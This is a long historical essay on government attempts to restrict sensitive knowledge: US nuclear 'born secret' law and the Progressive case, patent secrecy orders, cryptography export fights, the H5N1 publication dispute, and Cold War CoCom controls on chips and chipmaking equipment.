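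After Hiroshima, the government had to decide how much to tell the public. Thousands of people each knew part of the story, and it was no longer a secret that a bomb could work. In August 1945 the government released an official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. Smyth writes, for instance, that in 1939 the Uranium Committee recommended buying four tons of graphite to measure how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. Five years before the history was released, Pegram had asked Fermi to keep the result of that line of work secret.

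The book also let project scientists discuss anything in it, but Groves warned in the foreword that anyone who disclosed more risked prosecution. The book did not describe implosion, the use of explosives to squeeze plutonium until it can sustain a chain reaction. Wellerstein notes that officials at first meant never to release that idea. They released it in 1951 to use as evidence against Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, who were accused of spying for the Soviet Union.

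### Restricted Data

Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of the atomic energy law, in December 1945, left basic research free and restricted only related technical information. The draft had a section on the dissemination of information, but the Act that Truman signed in August 1946 had one on the control of information instead.

Legislators found it hard to draw a line between basic science and technology. Then, in February 1946, the press reported that a Soviet spy ring had operated in Canada, a story Groves had leaked himself. Wellerstein says that Groves was not very worried about the ring, which had not reached anything he considered important, but the news badly hurt opponents of secrecy. Congress was also concerned that the Espionage Act of 1917 was too weak. The committee handling McMahon's bill added the secrecy clause in April, and the House later made death the maximum penalty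 for misusing the protected information.

The 1946 Act defined *Restricted Data* as "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", together with data on producing fissionable material and on using it to generate power. The definition did not depend on who had produced the data or whether the government had seen it. Such information was therefore "born secret", meaning that it was secret as soon as it existed, and officials could decide only whether to release it.

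The "born secret" idea follows from a definition in the Act that covers all such data and a clause that lets the AEC take items out, although the Act does not use the phrase. According to Wellerstein, the drafters tried several awkward wordings because they wanted the AEC to enforce secrecy without letting it make things secret on its own authority. So Congress defined in the law itself what was secret. This limited the agency's discretion, but it also extended secrecy to data in private notebooks. A physicist working alone may lawfully invent a new way to enrich uranium, but may not tell anyone who lacks a clearance. Quist points out that the physicist might not even be allowed to keep the notes.

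The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept this structure and most of the definition, adding the design of weapons. The more important change was to the test for declassification. Under the 1946 Act, the AEC could release data only if publication would not "adversely affect" national defence and security. Almost any useful reactor paper might help a foreign weapons programme a little, so a strict official could withhold nearly everything. The 1954 Act allowed release without "undue risk", which let officials accept a small danger in return for a large benefit. It also required the AEC to review its secrets continuously.

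The law now listed industrial progress and public understanding as reasons to share information. The AEC soon created permits that let companies see secret data for civilian work. Officials could also move facts about the military use of weapons, rather than their design, into a separate category that soldiers with ordinary clearances could read.

### Private centrifuges and private fusion

For some years the government had little trouble with private researchers, because few people outside its programme could do nuclear work. The press was a more likely source of disclosures. In March 1950 the AEC asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by Hans Bethe, who had worked on the wartime bomb. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed 3,000 printed copies.

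By the 1960s companies were doing their own research, and four of them worked on gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas so that the heavier atoms move outwards. A centrifuge plant can be smaller than the plants the AEC then ran and uses far less electricity, so a government could hide one more easily. In the mid-to-late 1960s the AEC asked the four companies to stop, and they did. They had started with AEC permits to see secret data, so they were in a poor position to argue.

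Laser fusion caused a longer dispute. In this method, lasers squeeze and heat a pellet of heavy hydrogen until its atoms fuse. The aim is to generate power, but the physics overlaps with that of the hydrogen bomb, and the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California had worked on it in secret. Around the end of the 1960s, Keith Brueckner, a former weapons physicist, began filing patents on the idea for a private company, KMS Fusion. In *Interview of Keith Brueckner*, Wellerstein (2008) asked him how he came to the idea of compressing the fuel and what he already knew about a related weapons technique. An official would have had trouble telling whether Brueckner's ideas were new or came from his weapons work.

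The government kept some laser fusion research secret and declassified other work. A former head of classification at the Department of Energy, which later took over the AEC's secrecy powers, told the Federation of American Scientists that he recalled officials treating some of KMS's technology as classified. But Inverse reports that Brueckner's patents led the government to declassify Livermore's earliest laser fusion work in the 1970s. KMS fell apart after achieving much less than Brueckner had promised. Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (1994) reports that other parts of the Livermore programme stayed secret until a decision in December 1993, by which time researchers in Japan and Germany wanted the details for their own fusion work.

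Since 1998, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy has been able to designate privately generated information as Restricted Data, and must do so personally and in writing. The first such decision, in June 2001, covered a laser method of separating isotopes. Publicly known uses of the power are rare, but a company that drops work after a quiet request leaves little public record, so the known cases are probably an undercount.

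### The *Progressive* case

Unlike the magazines and companies mentioned so far, *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Wisconsin, did not cooperate. In 1979 it planned to print "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It" by Howard Morland, a writer who opposed nuclear secrecy. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, the only time it has sued to stop a private party from revealing Restricted Data.

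Morland and the magazine said that everything in the article was already public or available to any diligent reader. They wanted to show citizens that secrecy gave them a false sense of security. The government replied that the article contained a core of unpublished concepts, and that even public facts could become dangerous when someone selected and combined them correctly. Bethe supported the government and swore that the text described the essential design of thermonuclear weapons.

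The trial judge, Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, found concepts in the article that he could not find in public sources. He accepted that it was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb needs a large, sophisticated industry and many skilled people. What concerned him was time. The article might let a medium-sized country skip some blind alleys. If he wrongly stopped the magazine, he would harm press freedom, but someone could correct that later, whereas a mistake the other way might contribute to a nuclear war. On 28 March he issued an injunction, which he believed to be the first of its kind in American history. (Whether it met the constitutional test for prior restraint is a question for a later section.)

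The secret lasted only a few more months. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc. (W.D. Wis.)* describes how physicists at the Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator, listing published sources that revealed the idea. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then explained the secret in a letter to another senator, which a newspaper also published. The government dropped its case, an appeals court lifted the injunction, and Morland's article appeared in November.

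The lawsuit also undermined the secrecy it was meant to protect. To obtain the injunction, the government had to say in open court that Morland had got important things right. A foreign weapons designer who had read a dozen speculative articles about the hydrogen bomb could now tell which one to take seriously. If officials had ignored the article, most readers could not have told whether it was correct.

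### Spies, rediscovery and three young physicists

The best-known failure of nuclear secrecy, Soviet espionage at Los Alamos, had happened decades earlier. In December 1946 Meredith Gardner, a US Army codebreaker, decrypted a 1944 Soviet cable that listed scientists working there. The decryption programme later led investigators to Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, to Julius Rosenberg and to many other spies. Compartmentalisation had hidden the bomb project from the American public better than from the Soviet Union. According to Hatz's summary of his work, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes that even security as tight as Los Alamos's would let key ideas leak quickly enough for rivals to stay close behind.

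Scientists in other countries could also reach the same conclusions on their own. Weart lists physicists in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union who started from the same published papers and independently concluded, in 1939 and early 1940, that a reactor was feasible if they could find a suitable moderator. Secrecy lasts longer when few people have reason to look for the idea, or when it depends on experiments few can afford.

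Livermore's Nth Country Experiment ran from May 1964 to April 1967, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), and tested whether a few capable physicists with no weapons background could design a credible bomb from unclassified sources. US intelligence analysts used "Nth country" to mean whichever state might get the bomb next.

The laboratory hired two new PhDs, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. Records released by the National Security Archive (2025) describe the rules. The physicists could read only open literature, though they had unclassified computing help. The weapon they designed had to have a militarily significant yield and be suitable for production in small numbers. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, because they might have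 learned from an expert's raised eyebrow that they were on the right track. They also needed security clearances, because any useful idea they had would be born secret.

The team chose to design a plutonium implosion bomb rather than a simple uranium gun bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima, partly because implosion offered a better basis for future weapons and partly because they found it a more interesting problem. Two reviewers at the laboratory remarked that a real government might care more about quick results. After about three person-years of work, the team had a design that a machine shop could have followed. The bomb would have been too big for a missile but small enough for an aircraft or a truck. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the final report, told them that it would have exploded with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

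The result is strong evidence that secrecy no longer protected the basic design of a fission bomb by the mid-1960s. It is weaker evidence about 1945, because the team knew that a bomb could work and had twenty years of published research on explosives and reactors, including whatever the AEC had declassified by then. Frank doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded, since these were in the top quarter of American PhDs. Nobody built the weapon. The Department of Energy still withholds the bibliography and most of the design, so outsiders cannot judge how much the team relied on what the report called possible security leaks.

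### What secrecy delayed, and what material delayed

The Livermore report also estimated what a small country would need to make the plutonium. For 50 kilograms, it would need a 200-megawatt reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million, 100 tons of uranium for fuel, and several hundred staff. Running costs would be about $10 million a year. Three people could design the bomb. Scarce material was therefore a far bigger obstacle to a first fission bomb than secret physics, at least once Hiroshima had shown that the bomb worked.

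Despite help from spies, the Soviet Union didn't start its first reactor until 25 December 1946, four years after Fermi's, and it tested its first bomb in 1949. Stolen papers could help it avoid mistakes, but it still had to find uranium, purify graphite and build plants in a country wrecked by war. Secrecy probably also delayed the program somewhat, since even the best-placed spies saw only part of the American work. No one can say how much of the four-year gap between the first American and Soviet bombs was due to secrecy.

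Hydrogen bombs are a better case for secrecy. The Livermore team saw no way to design a credible one without test explosions. In 1979, about 26 years after the United States succeeded, Judge Warren noted that only five countries had done so. But all five had plenty of fissile material, money and places to test, so the small number does not show that secrecy kept others out.

Frank thought a stolen blueprint would convey much less than people imagined, because weapons work depends on skills that engineers learn by practice. Such skills spread slowly even without secrecy laws, so some of the delay that officials credited to secrecy was due to the difficulty of the work.

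The strongest evidence that secrets mattered comes from cases in which the government regretted releasing them. Between 1955 and 1978 the United States declassified much nuclear information to help civilian industry and gain influence over foreign programmes. Quist reports that some of it helped other countries towards nuclear weapons more than officials had expected, and India's nuclear test in 1974 added to the concern. Officials believed they could not reclassify Restricted Data once they had declassified it, so in 1981 Congress gave the Department of Energy power to withhold some unclassified nuclear information, including the design of weapons and of plants that make fissile material. Secrecy about these plants can add to the delay caused by scarce material, because a country that does not know how to build one must work that out before it can produce any plutonium or enriched uranium.

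## What happened when governments tried to restrict cryptography and biology research?

Governments could back up nuclear secrecy by controlling scarce material, but cryptographers need only mathematics and a computer. Virologists need a good laboratory, which many countries have. Universities and private companies did much of the work in both fields, and the nuclear "born secret" rule didn't cover it. Officials relied instead on patent law, export law and the conditions on research grants.

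### Secrecy orders on patents

US patent law obliges an inventor to describe an invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it, so a published patent can help a foreign army as well as a competitor. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) describes how the government ordered some inventors to keep their applications secret during the First World War and again during the Second. In 1951 a peace treaty with Japan was about to end the wartime orders and release the applications, so Congress passed the Invention Secrecy Act, which allows such orders in peacetime too.

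The Patent Office screens every application. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, if the government has no property interest in an invention, the Commissioner of Patents first decides whether publication *might* harm national security. If so, he shows the application to the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy and other designated defence agencies, and everyone who reads it must sign a dated record. If one of these agencies decides that disclosure *would* be harmful, the commissioner must order secrecy, even if he disagrees. If the government does have a property interest, the interested agency can obtain an order by deciding only that disclosure *might* be harmful.

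A secrecy order lasts up to a year. The Patent Office must renew it for another year whenever the sponsoring agency affirms that the national interest still requires secrecy, and the law sets no limit on renewals. An order in force during a war lasts until a year after hostilities end, and one in force during a declared national emergency lasts until six months after the emergency ends. The emergency President Truman declared in 1950 kept orders in force until the late 1970s without annual renewal.

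While a secrecy order is in force, the Patent Office neither publishes the application nor grants the patent. The inventor may appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Anyone who knowingly discloses the invention without permission faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both. The office can also declare the invention abandoned, which ends the inventor's claims against the government. The law requires a licence for any foreign application filed within six months of the American one, to stop people avoiding review by going abroad.

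An inventor can claim compensation for the damage an order causes and for any use the government makes of the invention. If the inventor and the agency can't agree on a settlement, the U.S. Code lets the agency award at most 75% of the amount it considers fair, and the inventor must sue for the rest. The patent attorney Steve Hansen explains in a video, *Your patent sucks* (2026), that the loss is hard to prove because an invention nobody could sell has no sales record. Nestor cites a 1980 House report that found the right to compensation "more illusory than real".

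The latest official count covers fiscal year 2024. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* reproduces the Patent Office's figures:

| Fiscal year | New orders | Of these, on private inventors | Orders rescinded | In force at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 21 | 8 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 29 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 1 | 6 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 25 | 27 | 6,155 |
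| 2024 | 356 | 0 | 40 | 6,471 |

Hansen reports that 6,543 orders were in force in fiscal 2025 and that 18 new ones were imposed on private inventors, but he cites no source. The Navy and Air Force requested 281 of the 356 new orders in 2024. Some orders are fairly mild. The Patent Office issues three types, according to the Federal Register (2025), and 145 of the new orders in 2024 were the type that mainly enforces export controls. Inventors under this type can still seek patents in certain friendly countries, including Britain.

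Private inventors have little warning because the list of technologies that the Patent Office uses for screening is itself secret. The most recent readable version dates from 1971 and included chemical weapons, but also inflatable boats and solar generators. A 2009 version reached the public with nearly everything below the main headings blacked out, although Britain had released a similar list a year earlier with few cuts.

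The Act misses inventors who never seek a patent, and it can come too late for those who do, because US law lets them publish first and still apply within a year. Nestor argues that a 2013 change to patent law widened this gap, particularly for disclosures abroad.

Courts have rarely considered whether the orders violate the First Amendment. Nestor found only two relevant cases that raised the point. In one, inventors of a defence against heat-seeking missiles argued that the Air Force had stopped them talking to customers. The Air Force replied that the injury was in the past because it had lifted the order, and in 2015 the court agreed that it could not hear the claim. If an inventor sues while an order is still in force, the government may ask the court to exclude evidence, or even dismiss the case, to protect state secrets.

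### The dispute over cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Researchers at Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) then published a way to avoid this, called public-key cryptography. Each user publishes one key for encrypting messages and keeps secret a second key for decrypting them.

The MIT version, by Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, depends on multiplying two prime numbers. Suppose the receiver picks 3 and 11, publishes their product, 33, and tells senders to cube each message. To send the number 4, the sender cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and transmits the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to a secret exponent, 7, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. An eavesdropper who splits 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the secret exponent. Nobody has found a practical way to split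 a 600-digit product of two well-chosen primes.

This alarmed some officials at the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, gives the government's reasons. Publication might give foreign governments ciphers that the NSA couldn't break, alert them to weaknesses in their own, or expose American codes. The last problem would have taken years to fix, because some US equipment still in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War. But banks and businesses needed good encryption to protect against fraud and sabotage, so too much secrecy could also harm national security.

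In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, planned a symposium with several papers on the new methods. Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee who gave only his home address, wrote to warn the IEEE that presenting the papers might break the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, under which the government treated cryptography with defence uses as a munition. The IEEE went ahead, but professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the presenters would have their universities' legal backing. The government took no action. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, later denied that the agency had tried to suppress the research and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

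In 1978 the government issued official secrecy orders. One went to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had invented an encryption device. The university had applied for a patent through a foundation in October 1977. Six months later the Patent Office told Davida that he could face prison if he described the device's principles to anyone except federal agents. The letter gave no reason, no end date and no indication of how to appeal.

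Carl Nicolai and two fellow engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they hoped to sell. The Patent Office told them the Army was responsible. According to Reason's *Data Privacy*, files later showed that the Army's reviewer had advised against secrecy and that the NSA was behind the order. The inventors needed a permit even to discuss the patent with a man who was helping them. They took their story to the journal *Science*, which published it in September 1978.

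Public protest led the government to withdraw both orders, Davida's in June 1978 and the Seattle one in October. The law allowed the government to keep them in force, but the people affected did not work for the government and had the support of colleagues, universities and reporters.

### Grants and voluntary review

Officials had more success with research funding. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much academic research in the United States, agreed in 1977 to show cryptography proposals to the NSA, but kept the final decision and said it would not accept a negative recommendation without reasons. In 1980 the NSA objected to proposals from Adleman and Rivest because it thought open publication of the likely results would seriously harm national security. It suggested that they seek NSA funding instead.

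The NSF itself paid for Adleman's project, on the condition that he report any results that might need classification and hold them back for up to sixty days during a review. MIT, where Rivest worked, objected to this wording. The university already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA at the same time as it sent them to other experts for comment. After negotiating different terms, Rivest received his grant in September 1981.

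Meanwhile the American Council on Education had set up a Public Cryptography Study Group of nine members, including mathematicians, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. The group considered compulsory review of all cryptography papers but rejected it, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt they could not judge how much secrecy the country needed. It recommended a voluntary trial in which authors would send manuscripts to the NSA and a journal at the same time, and the agency would reply promptly with any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser, but would also be free to ignore the advice and publish.

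Davida, also a member, dissented. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge useful in a working code, and he feared that the voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It raised national security concerns about only two, and Wallerstein reports that all parties were satisfied with how those cases were resolved. He doubts the scheme would transfer easily to other sciences. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of them colleagues, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA also understood the subject because it used codes itself.

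The NSA still worried that a major breakthrough might appear in print before its reviewers could react, and that this would become more likely as companies hired more cryptographers. The most important breakthrough, public-key cryptography, was already in print. British government mathematicians had worked out its main ideas by the early 1970s and kept them secret until 1997, but American academics had found them independently within a few years.

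### Bernstein's lawsuit and the end of strict export rules

By the 1990s the dispute had moved from papers to software. American companies could sell strong encryption at home, but for general export they usually had to shorten the keys, often to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a researcher in France used spare computing time to break a message encrypted by the export version of the Netscape web browser in eight days.

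US export rules treated the same information differently depending on its form. In 1994 the State Department let an engineer, Philip Karn, export a printed textbook containing encryption programs but refused permission for a disk with the same programs, even though foreign readers could type them in from the book.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed an export licence, and it said he did. He sued in 1995. The following year, Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code, the text that programmers write, counts as speech. She then ruled that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. President Clinton had meanwhile moved control of civilian encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, and in 1997 Patel rejected that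 department's rules too.

An appeals panel agreed with her by two votes to one in May 1999. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, that applicants could wait indefinitely for an answer and that a refused applicant had no proper access to a court. A larger panel of the same court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the ruling, so it no longer counts as precedent.

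In January 2000, before that rehearing, the Commerce Department gave up most of the restrictions. Companies could sell mass-market encryption with keys of any length to most countries after a one-time technical review. Programmers could post freely available source code online if they told the government where to find it. Also in 2000, a different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code. Bernstein's case ended in 2003, when Patel dismissed it after the government said it did not intend to enforce the remaining rules against him.

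Bernstein's victories showed the government that it might lose in a higher court, but commercial pressure probably did more to change the rules. Online shopping needed strong encryption, foreign companies were selling it, and American software firms complained that they were losing customers without any benefit to security.

### The H5N1 influenza papers

By 2011, the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. Two teams, partly funded by the US National Institutes of Health, wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread through the air. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam altered the virus and passed it through a series of ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group, based mainly at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, built a hybrid of H5N1 and the 2009 pandemic virus. Both groups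 produced viruses that spread between ferrets in neighbouring cages.

The teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the US government, asked them to publish their general conclusions but remove the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board had no legal power to enforce this request. The journals delayed publication while officials looked for a way to give the full papers to public health workers and researchers who needed them.

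Officials could not find a practical way to do this. The virus was circulating in Asia and Egypt, so many of the people with the best claim to the details worked outside the United States, and some had supplied virus samples on the understanding that they would share in the results. Sending unpublished methods abroad raised problems under export law, and freedom of information requests might force the government to release papers it held. In February 2012, participants in a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured full publication after a delay.

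The board reconsidered in March, after reading revised papers and hearing from the scientists. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and twelve to six for full publication of Fouchier's. Its members now thought the data would not immediately help someone misuse the virus, and that knowing the mutations could help countries monitor outbreaks. Fouchier had also made clear that ferrets infected through the air did not die. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained that officials had chosen the meeting's agenda and speakers to produce this result. Both papers appeared by the end of June.

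The Dutch government used a legal power that the American board lacked when it told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his revised manuscript to *Science*. European Union export rules cover technical knowledge about dangerous pathogens. He applied under protest and received a licence in April 2012. His institution challenged the requirement, but a Dutch court upheld it in 2013, finding that the EU's exemption for basic scientific research did not cover his work. An appeals court set that judgment aside in 2015 because Fouchier already had his licence and the institution therefore no longer had a legal interest in the case. The Dutch state had shown that it could delay a scientific paper, but no higher court decided whether it had the right to do so.

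Since then, US policy has dealt mainly with which experiments the government funds. In 2014, the government stopped new funding for work that might make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread. It replaced this pause with case-by-case review in 2017. A broader policy, issued in 2024, was due to take effect in May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days, pause federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime, and end funding for such work in China and some other countries. He also asked for a plan to cover research done without federal money, which grant conditions cannot control.

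### Why some restrictions held

Restrictions lasted longest when they applied to people who depended on the government. A defence contractor loses little by obeying a secrecy order, because the government is usually the customer for the invention and may offer more work. A private inventor, by contrast, may lose the whole market. This helps to explain why thousands of secrecy orders remain in force with almost no litigation, while the two imposed on outsiders in 1978 lasted only months.

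Timing also mattered, because a funding agency can act before an experiment starts, when there is no result to leak. The biosecurity board saw the H5N1 work only after Fouchier had described it at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and reviewers and colleagues had read the manuscripts. Even if the board had insisted on cuts, it could not have recalled those copies of the manuscripts.

Export rules controlled products much better than ideas. A company such as Netscape had offices, customers and a reputation to protect, so for years it shipped software with weaker encryption abroad. Individuals were harder to stop. Philip Zimmermann's encryption program PGP appeared in 1991 and soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years, then dropped the case in 1996 without charging him.

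The weaker products also endangered Americans. Many websites still accepted the short export keys long after the rules changed, and in 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them.

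## Did Cold War controls keep chips and chip research from the Soviet bloc?

Chips should be easier to control than encryption programs, which people can reproduce by typing in code from a book. From 1950 the United States and its allies tried to keep advanced electronics from the communist states through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). CoCom is the closest precedent for today's controls on AI chips because it covered the same industry and depended on allies in the same way.

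### A committee without a treaty

CoCom's seven founding members were the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. By 1953 Canada, West Germany, Japan and five others had joined. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter in a 1979 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, the founders probably never put their agreement in writing. Members had no legal duty to obey CoCom's decisions, and CoCom could not punish a government that ignored them. Each country enforced the rules through its own export law.

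At first the United States could also use aid to put pressure on Western Europe. In 1949 it gave Western Europe nearly $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion. A US law of the early 1950s let the government cut off aid to countries that sold embargoed goods to communist states, though it never did so. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, and American pressure had less effect.

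CoCom kept one list for munitions, one for atomic energy and one for industrial goods with military uses. Chips, computers and chipmaking machines were on the industrial list. Members agreed not to sell the most sensitive industrial items to communist countries at all, to sell others only in limited quantities, and to watch how buyers used the rest. The embargo list grew from 86 items in 1949 to 285 during the Korean War, then shrank to 149 by 1976.

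A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item applied to its own government, which took the request to CoCom's weekly meeting in Paris, where every member had to agree. Changes to the lists also needed unanimity, so any one government could keep a new product off the list or block a sale once the product was on it. Members approved many sales. In 1978 they granted 1,035 exceptions, 500 of them for the United States, which had a reputation as the strictest member. American firms led the world in computers, so they had the most to sell.

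CoCom kept its lists secret, but the United States published its own and marked the items it controlled alone, so readers could infer which items CoCom controlled. The American list had separate entries for integrated circuits, computers, and equipment that made or tested electronic components. One gap in coverage was electronics-grade silicon, the raw material for chips, which Soviet buyers openly bought by the hundreds of tons before 1980. CoCom added it only in 1984, along with printed circuit boards and some ceramics used in chipmaking, according to *Cocom Feuds Over Trade to East Bloc*. The same article reports that the United States gave up trying to turn CoCom into a treaty body because West European delegates had warned that their parliaments would not accept one.

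The rules also loosened and tightened as relations with the Soviet Union changed. The National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls* records that the United States and its allies approved the export of semiconductor factories to the Soviet Union during the détente years after 1969. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States persuaded its partners to stop granting exceptions for the Soviet Union. Throughout the Cold War, the United States also controlled more items than CoCom did and required foreign companies to get American permission before re-exporting American goods.

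### Copying, front companies and seven computers

Much of what is known about Soviet methods comes from *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), a white paper by the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The Pentagon published it to argue for tighter controls, so it probably stresses the danger. But it draws on Soviet officials' accounts of what they had ordered and received, probably including papers that a KGB officer passed to French intelligence.

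The Soviet Military Industrial Commission, which oversaw weapons development, collected requests from twelve industries for Western documents and sample products. It set aside about half a billion roubles a year for them, which the Pentagon put at $1.4 billion in purchasing power. Intelligence officers collected most of these, and engineers took the samples apart. The Soviet KR580IK80A microprocessor, for instance, was a modified version of Intel's 8080A, and its makers kept the equivalent of the American part number to avoid confusion. Soviet missiles and other weapons used copies of a Texas Instruments chip family from the mid-1970s. The Ryad computers copied the architecture of IBM's large machines.

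The Soviet trade ministry and the intelligence services also bought production machines in bulk, because stolen samples alone could not equip a factory. In one year of the early 1970s they illegally acquired 30 crystal pullers (which grow the silicon), 99 diffusion furnaces (which add the impurities that make it work as a circuit), and 10 mask aligners (which position the pattern for printing). By the early 1980s they had acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of chipmaking equipment, some of it uncontrolled and bought legally. American officials had identified more than 300 firms in over 30 countries as taking part in illegal diversions.

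Richard Mueller, a West German trader, ran one of the largest smuggling networks. He had worked with Soviet buyers since the early 1970s, met them in Moscow to avoid attention, and at one time controlled more than 75 firms in Europe and the United States. Dealers like him found the goods, set up false buyers and arranged shipping. The Soviet side usually paid by letter of credit and took almost no legal risk.

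In 1983 Mueller tried to send the Soviet Union seven VAX computers made by the Digital Equipment Corporation. They were powerful for their size, and Soviet engineers could have used them to design chips. His dummy firms in South Africa and West Germany bought the equipment in the United States. Part of it then travelled towards Sweden on a container ship, the *Elgaren*, which was due to stop in Hamburg for seven hours.

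US officials warned their West German colleagues one day before the ship arrived. A Hamburg judge refused a search warrant for lack of evidence, but three appeal judges reversed him as the deadline approached, according to TIME's *Last-Minute Bust in Hamburg*. German customs officers detained the equipment on 9 November. The US Treasury Secretary's letter of thanks, *Letter to Gerhard Stoltenberg from Donald T. Regan* (1983), confirms the date. Later that month Swedish officials stopped more of the equipment in the port of Helsingborg, one hour before it was due to leave, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1983). American officials first described the Swedish cargo as a complete missile guidance system, but two years later the Pentagon's white paper described it as computers, peripherals and software.

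The seizure depended on a tip, a helpful ally, a neutral country that chose to cooperate and an appeal court that could sit within hours. Other shipments got through without anyone breaking a law. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reported that computers and related equipment worth about $11 million went to East Germany in 1986 through Austria, which was neutral and outside CoCom. Companies in CoCom countries also evaded the controls. In the early 1980s Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg secretly sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. The sales caused an uproar in Congress when they became public in 1987.

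The Americans also used the smuggling routes. From late 1983 the CIA passed faked or incomplete technical papers, including chip designs, to Soviet scientists through business intermediaries, according to Chronik der Mauer's *December 1983*. Engineers put a mocking message to Soviet copiers on a later VAX chip.

### How large was the Soviet lag?

The Pentagon's white paper estimated that the Western lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in 1985, and attributed most of that change to equipment the Soviets had acquired. A 1983 US intelligence estimate, released in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, also called Western technology a major factor in Soviet advances in chips and computers.

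Such figures depend on what analysts compare. For supercomputers, the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* compared delivery dates. The first American commercial machine reached a customer in 1976, and the agency did not expect a Soviet one before 1985, a gap of at least nine years. Measuring by first samples can make a lag look shorter than it is, because a laboratory may copy a chip long before a factory can make it cheaply and reliably. According to the white paper, Soviet basic research was sound, but industry struggled to turn advanced devices into useful hardware it could mass-produce.

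Copying was also getting harder. An engineer who wants to reproduce a chip must trace its connections, understand how they fit together and then master the process for making it. By the mid-1980s the newest chips had hundreds of thousands of connections. Pentagon analysts expected this difficulty to widen the gap again.

### What the controls cost Western firms

The best-known estimate of the controls' cost comes from William Finan, a consultant to a National Academies panel. His *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls* put the cost at $9.3 billion and 188,000 American jobs in 1985, based on a survey of exporters, interviews and a sample of licence applications.

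| Cost to US firms in 1985 | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Lost exports to non-communist countries | 5.9 |
| Lost exports to communist countries | 1.4 |
| Administration | 0.5 |
| Reduced research spending | 0.5 |
| Refused licences | 0.5 |
| Lost profits | 0.5 |

Most of the loss was in trade with friendly countries. About 97% of the sales that needed a US licence went to Western destinations, where the licence was meant to stop buyers from passing the goods on. Customers had a reason to buy from Japan or Europe instead if they could get a similar product there without the paperwork. Finan found the heaviest costs in low- and medium-grade technology, where foreign suppliers sold much the same products and the controls therefore did least for security.

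Finan tried to keep his estimate low and left out long-term damage to customer relations. But his total counts some losses twice, because it adds lost sales to lost profits, and some of the workers and money would have gone to other uses. He put the wider loss to national output at $17.1 billion, about 0.4% of the US economy at the time.

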